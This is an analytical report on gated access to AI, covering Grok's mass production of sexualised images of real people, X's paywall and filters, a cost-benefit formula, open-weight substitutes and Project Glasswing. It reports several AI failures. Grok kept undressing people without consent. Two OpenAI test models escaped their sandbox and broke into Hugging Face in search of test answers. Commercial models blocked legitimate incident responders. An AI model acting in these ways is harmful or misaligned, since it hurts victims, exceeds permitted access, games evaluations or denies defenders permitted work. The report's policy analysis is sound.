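Anonymity may not have been the main obstacle to stopping the abuse, however. CIR examined 1,625 requests for abusive images sent to Grok in one hour on 7 January, and looked at 20 of the most prolific accounts. Only six had joined in 2025, so most were not throwaway accounts. CIR located 16 of the 20, at least roughly, without billing records. A card number might have given the police a name, but X could have suspended the accounts without one.

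xAI had relied on similar reasoning before. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation into both companies, describes xAI's privacy assessment of Grok. The company limited how many requests people could make without logging in, so that any misuse would probably come from an account it could ban. In the event, thousands of people made abusive requests publicly from their own accounts.

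An identity check costs the provider money for each person who takes it, while a paywall brings in money from whatever use remains.

### How X opened and closed the feature

When Grok's image generation launched, only X's premium subscribers could use the chatbot (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X’s chatbot*). In December 2024, X opened Grok to everyone, with limits on free use (PPC Land). The January 2026 paywall therefore partly restored a restriction X had removed a year earlier.

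| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Grok starts generating images, for paying X users |
| December 2024 | X makes Grok free to all users, with limits |
| March 2025 | Users can tag Grok's public account in a post and ask for an image |
| About April 2025 | Users can also ask the account to edit an existing image |
| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, keeps edited faces closer to the original |
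| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures across X |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X limits image requests to Grok's public account to subscribers |
| 14–15 January 2026 | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, which applies to subscribers too |

The December button made editing much easier. It worked on other people's pictures, and those who had posted them could not opt out. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that some users suggested posting photos as GIFs, which lowered the picture quality but kept the button from appearing.

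On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for an image that sexualised two young girls. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began investigating that day. Three days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest in Grok's image editing, which had existed for months, rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 in the nine days before.

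Sources differ by a day on when the paywall began. Conger and colleagues give 8 January, as does the Canadian commissioner, but Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) dates the new replies to Friday 9 January. Time zones may explain the difference.

The paywall covered only one route to the tool. Belanger (2026), in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*, found that non-subscribers could no longer get an edit by replying to Grok's account, but could still use the edit button on X's website or press and hold a picture in X's phone app. Grok's own app and website also stayed free, and CIR found that the website didn't require a login.

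These routes differed mainly in publicity, since Grok's account posted its pictures in the public thread, often directly under the victim's photo, while pictures from the other routes stayed private until the user shared them. Belanger concluded that X had at best limited the public's exposure to the images. Limiting exposure would still matter to victims, since public humiliation was part of the abuse, but a user could download a picture made elsewhere and post it on X.

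### Counting the images

The first widely quoted estimate came from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported Oh's finding that the account posted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, making up 85% of its output. Five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour over the same period.

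Conger and colleagues started from the nine-day total of 4.4 million images, which came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, posted from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether those images were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the 525,000 met both tests, which gives 1.8 million images when applied to the total.

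The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, used a longer period and a broader definition. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. Its definition of a sexualised image included anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the 20,000 (65%) as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3.0 million.

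Dividing each total by the number of hours makes the estimates easier to compare.

| Estimate | Period | What counted | Sexualised images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 9 days, 31 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 11 days, 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 3.0 million | 11,400 |

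The estimates are of the same order of magnitude, and the last two differ largely because they use different definitions. CCDH used a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone would shift its total by only about 1% either way. Its estimate for children is less precise because it extrapolates from 101 images to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone makes anything from about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible.

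Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of the output, Grok's account was posting about 7,900 an hour. Tweet Binder's count averages about 20,400 an hour over the nine days. Oh may have captured only some of the posts, or counted them differently, so 6,700 could well be too low.

These definitions also don't consider consent. A swimwear edit of a user's own photo would count, and so would a sexualised image of an invented character. Most requests were probably not like this, since the European non-profit AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to other people. But the totals are estimates of all sexualised images, so the number made without consent must be somewhat lower.

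### The fall after the paywall

After the paywall began, Oh put the rate at roughly 1,500 harmful images an hour. Compared with the earlier rate, this is a fall of:

(6,700 − 1,500) ÷ 6,700 = 78%

A figure from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) seems to explain this exactly. Verified users made 22% of Grok's images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and everyone else had stopped, output would have fallen by 78%.

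The match is probably a coincidence. The 22% refers to all images, and Oh's rates only to harmful ones. Some free users presumably subscribed to keep the feature, and some subscribers may have stopped using it. More importantly, xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on 8 January, the same day as the paywall, it also stopped Grok's public account from answering prompts for sexualised images of identifiable people. 404 Media found subscribers still getting such images on 9 January, so the block was incomplete, but it may have stopped some requests that the paywall would otherwise appear to have stopped.

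With one short measurement before the paywall and one after, Oh's figures can't separate the effect of the price from other changes that week, or even from ordinary variation between days. Musk had warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Governments were opening investigations, and X says it was suspending the worst offenders. Some users may have been frightened off, and others may have lost interest in a craze that was over a week old. The two measurements may also use different definitions, since one counts "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images and the other "harmful" ones.

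The largest gap in the evidence is whether edits stopped or moved elsewhere. Oh counted images that Grok's account posted on X, so the count would fall either way if users stopped making edits or made them on the free app or website instead. When the Canadian commissioner asked for a breakdown of harmful images from the separate app and website, xAI said it had no reliable way to produce one.

X's own estimate is lower than 78%. In March it told the commissioner that its measures together had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner replied that the original total was unclear, so it was also unclear how many images remained.

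The paywall very likely reduced how much Grok's account posted in public, since most of its users lost access overnight. It is unknown how much the paywall reduced the total number of abusive images people made anywhere.

### Blocking the content for everyone

On 14 January, X announced measures to stop Grok's account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for subscribers. For new images generated from a written description, X said it would block real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", DW reported. In other countries, the announcement left users free to generate a picture of a celebrity in a bikini from a description, though they could no longer get one by uploading the celebrity's photo. X kept the paywall on Grok's account alongside both rules.

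AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of the images it sampled from Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January, but in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. A paywall, which restricts who can make requests rather than what they get, could produce this drop only if such images had made up a much larger share of free users' images than of subscribers'. For example, if the share for subscribers had always been 10%, the share for free users would have needed to be about 65%. A content filter is a simpler explanation, and the timing fits the block that xAI says it placed on the account on 8 January.

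CIR's sample suggests that even a simple filter could have worked early on. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone. X could have blocked those phrases without affecting ordinary edits. Users would have found new wording, as some already had, but that takes more effort than copying a phrase from another post.

The block was much weaker outside Grok's public account. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters, who gave the Grok chatbot photos of themselves and one another with clothes on. They invented stories in which the person in the photo had not agreed to the edit. From 14 to 16 January, Grok produced a sexualised image for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 17 of those cases, the reporter had said the purpose was to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January,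 it complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, a drop that could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts every time.

Conger and colleagues also reported that Grok's public account was no longer producing images in such large numbers. The account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Matthews (2026) reported that non-subscribers could still use the edit button on X on 15 January, the day after X said that only subscribers could edit images.

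Tests of the separate app and website gave mixed results. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that Grok refused to make a sexual image for Euronews a day later. A reporter for The Verge later got Grok to undress him in photos for free, and on the website he didn't need an account. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggested that xAI might have fixed the problem only for women.

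A user who could not get past the content block on Grok's account could therefore turn to a free website, much as a user who would not pay could. The block improved on the paywall because it applied to subscribers, whom the paywall had left with full access.

### Refuge's objection

Emma Pickering leads work on abuse through technology at Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity. While X was still relying on the paywall, she conceded that limiting the tool to paying users "may marginally reduce volume and improve traceability". Oh's figures suggest that the reduction on Grok's public account may have been more than marginal, but Pickering's caution is reasonable because so much went unmeasured.

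Pickering objected that traceability offers little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction. A billing record helps only if someone uses it, and by then the image exists and others may have copied it. Pickering also objected that X now profited from the harm, calling this "the monetisation of abuse". AI Forensics similarly wrote that X had monetised the restriction instead of removing the capability.

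X may have earned little from this. Even if 10,000 people had subscribed just to keep the feature, X would have received $80,000 a month at the $8 rate. Refuge's objection holds whatever the amount, because a company that earns money from each remaining user has less reason to remove the rest of the abuse than one that earns nothing from them. X could fairly reply that subscribers pay for many features and that most have no interest in undressing anyone, but Grok was offering people the subscription when it refused their image requests, whatever the image was.

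If a content block reliably stops sexualised edits of real people, subscribers are paying for ordinary photo editing, and the objection that a paywall earns money from abuse loses most of its force. xAI later combined the two measures on its separate Grok service. Responding to the Canadian commissioner's preliminary findings, it said it had improved its filters, barred free users from making images and videos in the service's Imagine tab, and limited how much they could make in the chat tab. In a report of 11 June, the commissioner welcomed the new safeguards but found that the companies had not yet shown them to work. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found such deepfakes still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the ones WIRED had identified.

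## Whether restricting access reduces harm

Restricting access prevents harm when it stops an attacker who has no equally good alternative, but it causes harm when it stops someone who would have fixed a flaw or ended an attack. A short formula puts both effects on the same scale and shows which facts matter most.

### Attackers stopped and defenders blocked

Suppose a provider can either gate a model or release it to everyone. Compared with the open release, the gate changes the total harm as follows:

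net harm avoided = A × d × (1 − r) × h − F × v

- A is the number of attackers who want the capability
- d is the share of them that the gate stops
- r is the share of stopped attackers who find an equal substitute
- h is the harm each attacker would do
- F is the number of defensive tasks that the gate blocks
- v is the harm that each of those tasks would have prevented

The invented pool of 10,000 applicants can supply some figures. It contained 100 attackers, and screening stopped 90 of them but also turned away 990 honest people. Suppose each attacker would do 1 unit of harm, and each honest person had one task that would have prevented 0.02 units. If half of the stopped attackers find a substitute, the result is:

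100 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 − 990 × 0.02 = 45 − 19.8 = 25.2

If 80% of them find a substitute, the same gate does slightly more harm than good:

100 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 − 990 × 0.02 = 18 − 19.8 = −1.8

The result changes sign at r = 0.78. The provider doesn't control r, because it depends on what other companies release. The result also depends on other assumptions.

| Case | Harm avoided | Harm from blocking defenders | Net |
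|---|---|---|---|
| Half of stopped attackers find a substitute | 45 | 19.8 | 25.2 |
| 80% find a substitute | 18 | 19.8 | −1.8 |
| 80% find a substitute, and so do 80% of blocked defenders | 18 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| 80% find a substitute, but each attacker would do five times the harm | 90 | 19.8 | 70.2 |

Widely available alternatives help both attackers and defenders, so they make restricting access less useful but also less of a burden on defenders. When the possible harm is very large, a restriction can be worthwhile even if most attackers get around it. The formula still overstates the benefit of restrictions in one respect, because it counts no harm from a stopped attacker who uses a slightly worse tool instead.

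Of these terms, a provider can most easily test d. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. Defense Access, the lowest approved tier, still blocked 46. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. The tiers therefore differ sharply in what they allow, but the test didn't measure how many people they stop. Attackers can disguise their requests, impersonate approved users or buy someone else's access, so the real d is lower than these block rates suggest.

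### What a rejected attacker can use instead

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares the leading open-weight model, GLM‑5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months as of May.

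The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in July with the previous version, GLM‑5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM‑5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

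GLM‑5.2 was also cheaper, at about $6 per task compared with $15 for the closed model it matched. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

With a six-month lag, r depends on which capability the attacker needs. An attacker who needs a capability that closed models had a year ago can download an open model that has it, so r is close to 1. An attacker who needs the newest model's best skill has no equal substitute until open models catch up. According to Anthropic, weaker models could also produce the exploit that led to Fable 5's suspension in June.

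Open-weight models also tend to refuse less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM‑5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. An attacker may therefore prefer a slightly weaker open model to a stronger one that keeps refusing.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The open models raise r, and the resold access lowers d. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It also said that good security practice would have prevented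 nearly all of them. Most of these attackers apparently didn't need the capabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic keep for their highest tiers.

This evidence can't show how many attackers the restrictions stopped, because the agency's reports don't include attacks that never happened. A restriction on any particular skill loses most of its effect within months, as open-weight models catch up, but it still matters while they lag behind. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting Anthropic's strongest models no longer matters.

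### Displacement after a deepfake site closed

Research on deepfake pornography gives a rough idea of what people do when they lose one means of access. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines two events. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, shut down after losing a service provider.

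Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. One was the anonymous forum 4chan, and they withheld the names of the other two to avoid sending them visitors. They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the two events. For each section that hosted deepfakes, they built a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site, chosen to match the deepfake section's activity before the events. Any later difference between the deepfake section and this average is the estimated effect.

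| Section | Change in posts per week | Change in active new contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | +111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | +11 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 (not significant) | No reliable estimate |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 (not significant) | No reliable estimate |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

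To check whether such changes could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the events had affected it. The rises on Website A, in Website B's AI-generated section and on 4chan were all more extreme than any of these comparisons, but 4chan had only ten sections to rank, too few for strong evidence. The researchers also read 1,000 opening posts sampled from 4chan's request board, and 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, and the posts often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

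The study found no sign that the two events reduced deepfakes on these sites. The study is weaker evidence that users moved there from MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes gained 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the estimated rise on Website A alone was more than five times that rate, so some of the growth must have come from elsewhere. AI tools were improving throughout the period, which alone may have made deepfake sections grow faster than other pornography. The rise on Website A also began in March, before either event, around the time British online safety rules took effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept that they can't separate these causes.

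Closing a site that shares images also has a different effect from restricting access to a tool that makes them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a large supply of such tools. People have adapted open-weight image models into tens of thousands of versions for making sexual images of real people, and "nudifier" apps let someone with no technical skill make them in minutes. For a person determined to make such an image, r is probably close to 1.

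Casual users may be much less likely to look for another tool when access is restricted. An undressing app called DeepNude had more than 95,000 active users in 2019, so the ability was years old when Grok's account began producing images by the million. Many Grok users probably made these images because the button was in front of them, and wouldn't have searched for an app. The fall in Grok's public images after the paywall is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the outside researchers who counted the images could see only those posted publicly on X.

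A direct test of r would compare two similar tools, one gated and one open, and follow the people denied access to the gated one. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro didn't do this, and the estimates from Epoch AI and AISI measure what substitutes can do, not how many people switch to them. Such a test would be hard to run because rejected attackers have little reason to tell researchers what they did next.

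### When safeguards block the responders

Honest applicants whom a provider turns away account for only part of F. Filters also block people who never thought to apply.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, explains that the models were taking the test with their refusals reduced when they escaped the test environment. The intrusion lasted about four days, and Hugging Face later rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

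Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the team turned to AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, too many for people to read quickly. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The team first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It then ran GLM‑5.2 on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days.

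Neither account includes how much time was lost to the refusals, so the case doesn't give a value for v. The loss was probably modest because Hugging Face had the staff and equipment to run a large open-weight model. Switching to that model also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. A hospital or a small firm under the same attack might have had no other model to switch to.

Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models, but it advised other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Lee gives the same advice and argues that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". In this case, the defender relied on a model that an attacker might also use to get around OpenAI's or Anthropic's access restrictions.

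Tiered access protects defenders best when they are approved before an emergency. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access programme after the incident, although the programme had existed since February. A company that doesn't expect to need special access may not apply until an attack has started. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, but this intrusion lasted only four.

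### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The formula leaves out a possible benefit of gating, which is that defenders who get a model first can fix flaws before attackers get access. Anthropic tried this on a large scale on 7 April 2026, when it gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

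The model soon found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both flaws.

Anthropic reported in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet services company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

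In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to its restricted cybersecurity programme, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that Anthropic had dropped a rule requiring partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Large American banks passed what they learned to smaller banks that had no access to the model, so some organisations outside the programme benefited too.

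The Hacker News reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic had found another 5,500 by October in its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far received a high or critical rating. Only some partners answered the survey that produced their figure, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

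Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and the counts of fixes are far smaller. They cover only part of the project.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the flaws | Found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic and partners, serious flaws only | Over 10,000 | No total given | No total given |
| 22 May | Anthropic's open-source scan | 23,019 possible flaws | 1,596 | 97 |
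| 6 October | Partners, April to July | At least 129,000 verified | No total given | No total given |
| 2 November | Anthropic's public ledger | 37,966 possible flaws | 5,083 | 217 |

The share of reported flaws with a recorded fix fell from about 6% in May to about 4% in November. The May figures for reports and fixes come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, as quoted in a message archived by Openwall (2026). The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

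Glasswing as a whole fixed more than the 217 flaws recorded as fixed in the ledger. The ledger began in May with the same 23,019 findings as Anthropic's open-source scan, so it apparently leaves out what partners found in their own code. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one release. The ledger may also be missing fixes within its own scope. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of flaws, about twice the number of recorded fixes.

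Even so, few of the open-source flaws were fixed. In May, Anthropic reported that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had sent them. It thought this count missed some patches and expected many more within the usual 90 days, but admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The 90 days have since passed for those early reports. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

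Checking the findings is a bottleneck too. Of the 1,752 apparently serious open-source flaws that people had assessed by May, 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. By October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, so it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, had received 45 reports through Glasswing by November. Poireault writes that Stenberg had examined 34 of them, rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. One project isn't enough to judge how accurate the reports are in general, but each false report takes time a volunteer could have spent on a real flaw.

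Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that maintainers had patched so few flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic replied to this kind of complaint in its May update, saying that publishing details before a fix is ready would put users at risk. That is a good reason to delay publication, but the delay also stops outsiders from checking the largest figures.

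VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Perhaps defenders fixed the others in time, or attackers had no use for them.

Some of the gains came without a restricted model. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which was generally available. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Having people ready to make repairs may matter more than having the strongest model.

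### Which harms a head start fits

A temporary gate can do lasting good if defenders finish their work before attackers catch up:

1. Approved defenders use the new model to find flaws.
2. Maintainers write and publish fixes.
3. Users install the fixes.
4. Attackers get a similar model and find fewer flaws left to exploit.

If this works, it lowers h for every later attacker, including those who use open-weight models, which the gate doesn't cover. The gate can therefore be worthwhile even if r eventually rises to 1. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

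In this case the preparation time was short. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM‑5.3 in August, four months after Glasswing began. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with comparable abilities had arrived. In their simulated tests, GLM‑5.3's safeguards failed 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also ranked GLM‑5.3 first among open-weight models for cybersecurity.

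Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in four months, but that was too short for many open-source projects, which had 4,866 reported flaws without a recorded fix in November. Attackers would still have to find those flaws themselves, but other people evidently can, since Anthropic had marked over 1,600 findings as duplicates by then. VulnCheck had also warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw.

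Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM‑5.3 could attack six recent versions of Firefox by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, though similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed. Defenders' head start therefore has to last until users have installed the update, and some machines, such as old hospital equipment, may take years to get one.

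More help with repairs would make better use of the time. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund that Anthropic set up in August to help open-source developers fix flaws. The fund consists of Claude credits, which can help a maintainer write a patch but don't pay for the hours spent checking it.

A head start is much less useful against sexual images of real people. A photograph of someone's face has no flaw that its owner can patch, so people are as exposed after a delay as they were before it. The delay would spare whoever would have been targeted in the meantime and might give lawmakers time to act, but it wouldn't lower h for later attackers as a software fix does.

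Blocking these edits also hinders almost no protective work, so F × v, the other side of the formula, is close to zero. Any restriction that stops just a few abusers therefore reduces harm on balance, even if all the others find another tool. But this supports blocking such edits for everyone, since tiered access would leave some users with the capability.

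## How tiers divide responsibility between provider and user

When a provider admits a user to a higher tier, its terms set out who must prevent misuse and who is responsible if it happens anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic set detailed duties for approved users of their security programmes. X required only a subscription to use Grok's image tool and warned users that they would be held responsible for anything illegal they made.

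### What an OpenAI customer promises

The participant terms on OpenAI's application form, which in August 2026 still used the programme's earlier name, Trusted Access for Cyber, bind the organisation that applies. The person who fills in the form makes four attestations:

- the answers are accurate and complete, as far as they know after reasonable checks
- they have authority to sign and have obtained the approvals they need inside the organisation
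- they will promptly tell OpenAI in writing if an answer is wrong or goes out of date
- the organisation accepts the terms

The organisation makes a stricter promise than the person who signs. It warrants that the answers are "true and correct in all respects", so even an honest mistake could put it in breach.

OpenAI can't verify what an applicant will do in future, but these promises make a later dispute simpler. Suppose the dishonest tester in the earlier example declares that the firm attacks only consenting clients, and then breaks into a former client's network. OpenAI only has to show that nobody authorised the attack, rather than prove what the tester intended when applying.

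An organisation may give access only to staff who need it, and it is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials. On a plain reading, this includes misuse by a rogue employee or by someone who steals a key. The organisation must also tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects either, even if that means reporting its own staff.

The most demanding clause is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If OpenAI has to pay a third party because someone used the credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must reimburse OpenAI, including for reasonable legal fees. The liability limits in the customer's main contract don't apply to this obligation.

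Suppose a tester at an approved firm shuts down a hospital's network, and a court orders OpenAI to pay $10 million. The firm has $1 million in assets. If the contract capped the firm's liability at $100,000, OpenAI would pay the other $9.9 million. With no cap, the firm would lose all its assets and OpenAI would still pay $9 million. The indemnity therefore protects OpenAI best against the mistakes of large companies, and hardly at all against a criminal using a shell company that has no assets. It may also deter small, honest firms, which one bad employee could bankrupt.

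The clause covers only breaches of the programme's terms. If a model damages a system on its own while the tester follows every rule, OpenAI can't use the clause to recover the cost. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to an indemnity are exempt from the clause. OpenAI also bars government users from using their access for offensive operations, and their contractors may use it only for the approved government work.

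### What Anthropic attaches to approval

Anthropic's September 2026 approval email allowed only the uses the applicant had described, and Anthropic could narrow or revoke the approval if the applicant did anything else. An applicant's stated purpose is weak evidence of intent at admission, but it sets a limit against which Anthropic can check later conduct.

Under the October rules, Anthropic vets the organisation, which is then responsible for its people. An administrator can add eligible colleagues without a new application if they meet the tier's security requirements. Anthropic is raising those requirements. From 15 December 2026, even members of the lowest tier must use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and replace API keys with a safer way for software to log in.

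Anthropic keeps the decision on whom to admit, and bases it partly on who might end up with the capability, regardless of the applicant's honesty or intentions. It considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Both companies can end access at their discretion. Anthropic ties this to policy violations. OpenAI may take any action it thinks necessary to protect its services or its business, including suspension without a refund. A member can therefore lose access without doing anything wrong, as happened to some Blue members after a verification error by OpenAI.

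A provider's terms, such as Project Glasswing's original limits on sharing findings, can also prevent a user from acting responsibly. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic loosened those limits in May 2026 under pressure from lawmakers, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

### Who stands between the model and the client

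By default, Anthropic allows approved members to do only internal work, meaning security work on their own code, products and infrastructure. It also counts independent bug bounty research as internal, even though it involves other companies' systems. Work for customers needs a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements by how close the customer gets to the model.

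| Arrangement | Who directs Claude | What the customer receives | Open to applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The approved firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or patched code | Yes |
| Constrained product | The product's fixed design; customers may only trigger or configure it | Results, without the model's raw output | Yes, for defensive work with data retention |
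| Unconstrained product | Customers, for example by writing prompts | This can include the model's responses as written | No |

In a managed service, a vetted tester reviews each request and can refuse a client who wants to attack a competitor. A constrained product has no tester reviewing each request, so its design has to prevent such an attack. An unconstrained product would give unvetted customers much the same access as the approved firm, which would defeat the purpose of vetting the firm. Anthropic has been opening these arrangements in that order. In early October it was accepting applications for managed services, while companies with products could only register interest.

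When a firm provides a managed service, Anthropic still relies on it to check its clients. A client may claim to own a network that belongs to someone else, and Anthropic may never learn the client's name. To get approval, the firm confirms six security commitments and accepts a separate partner agreement. If it serves customers without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

OpenAI similarly limits Daybreak itself to internal work, and companies that serve clients must apply to a partner programme. It offers partners two routes: a managed service, in which trained partner staff stay "hands-on-keyboard", and product integrations, which give customers selected results inside tools they already use.

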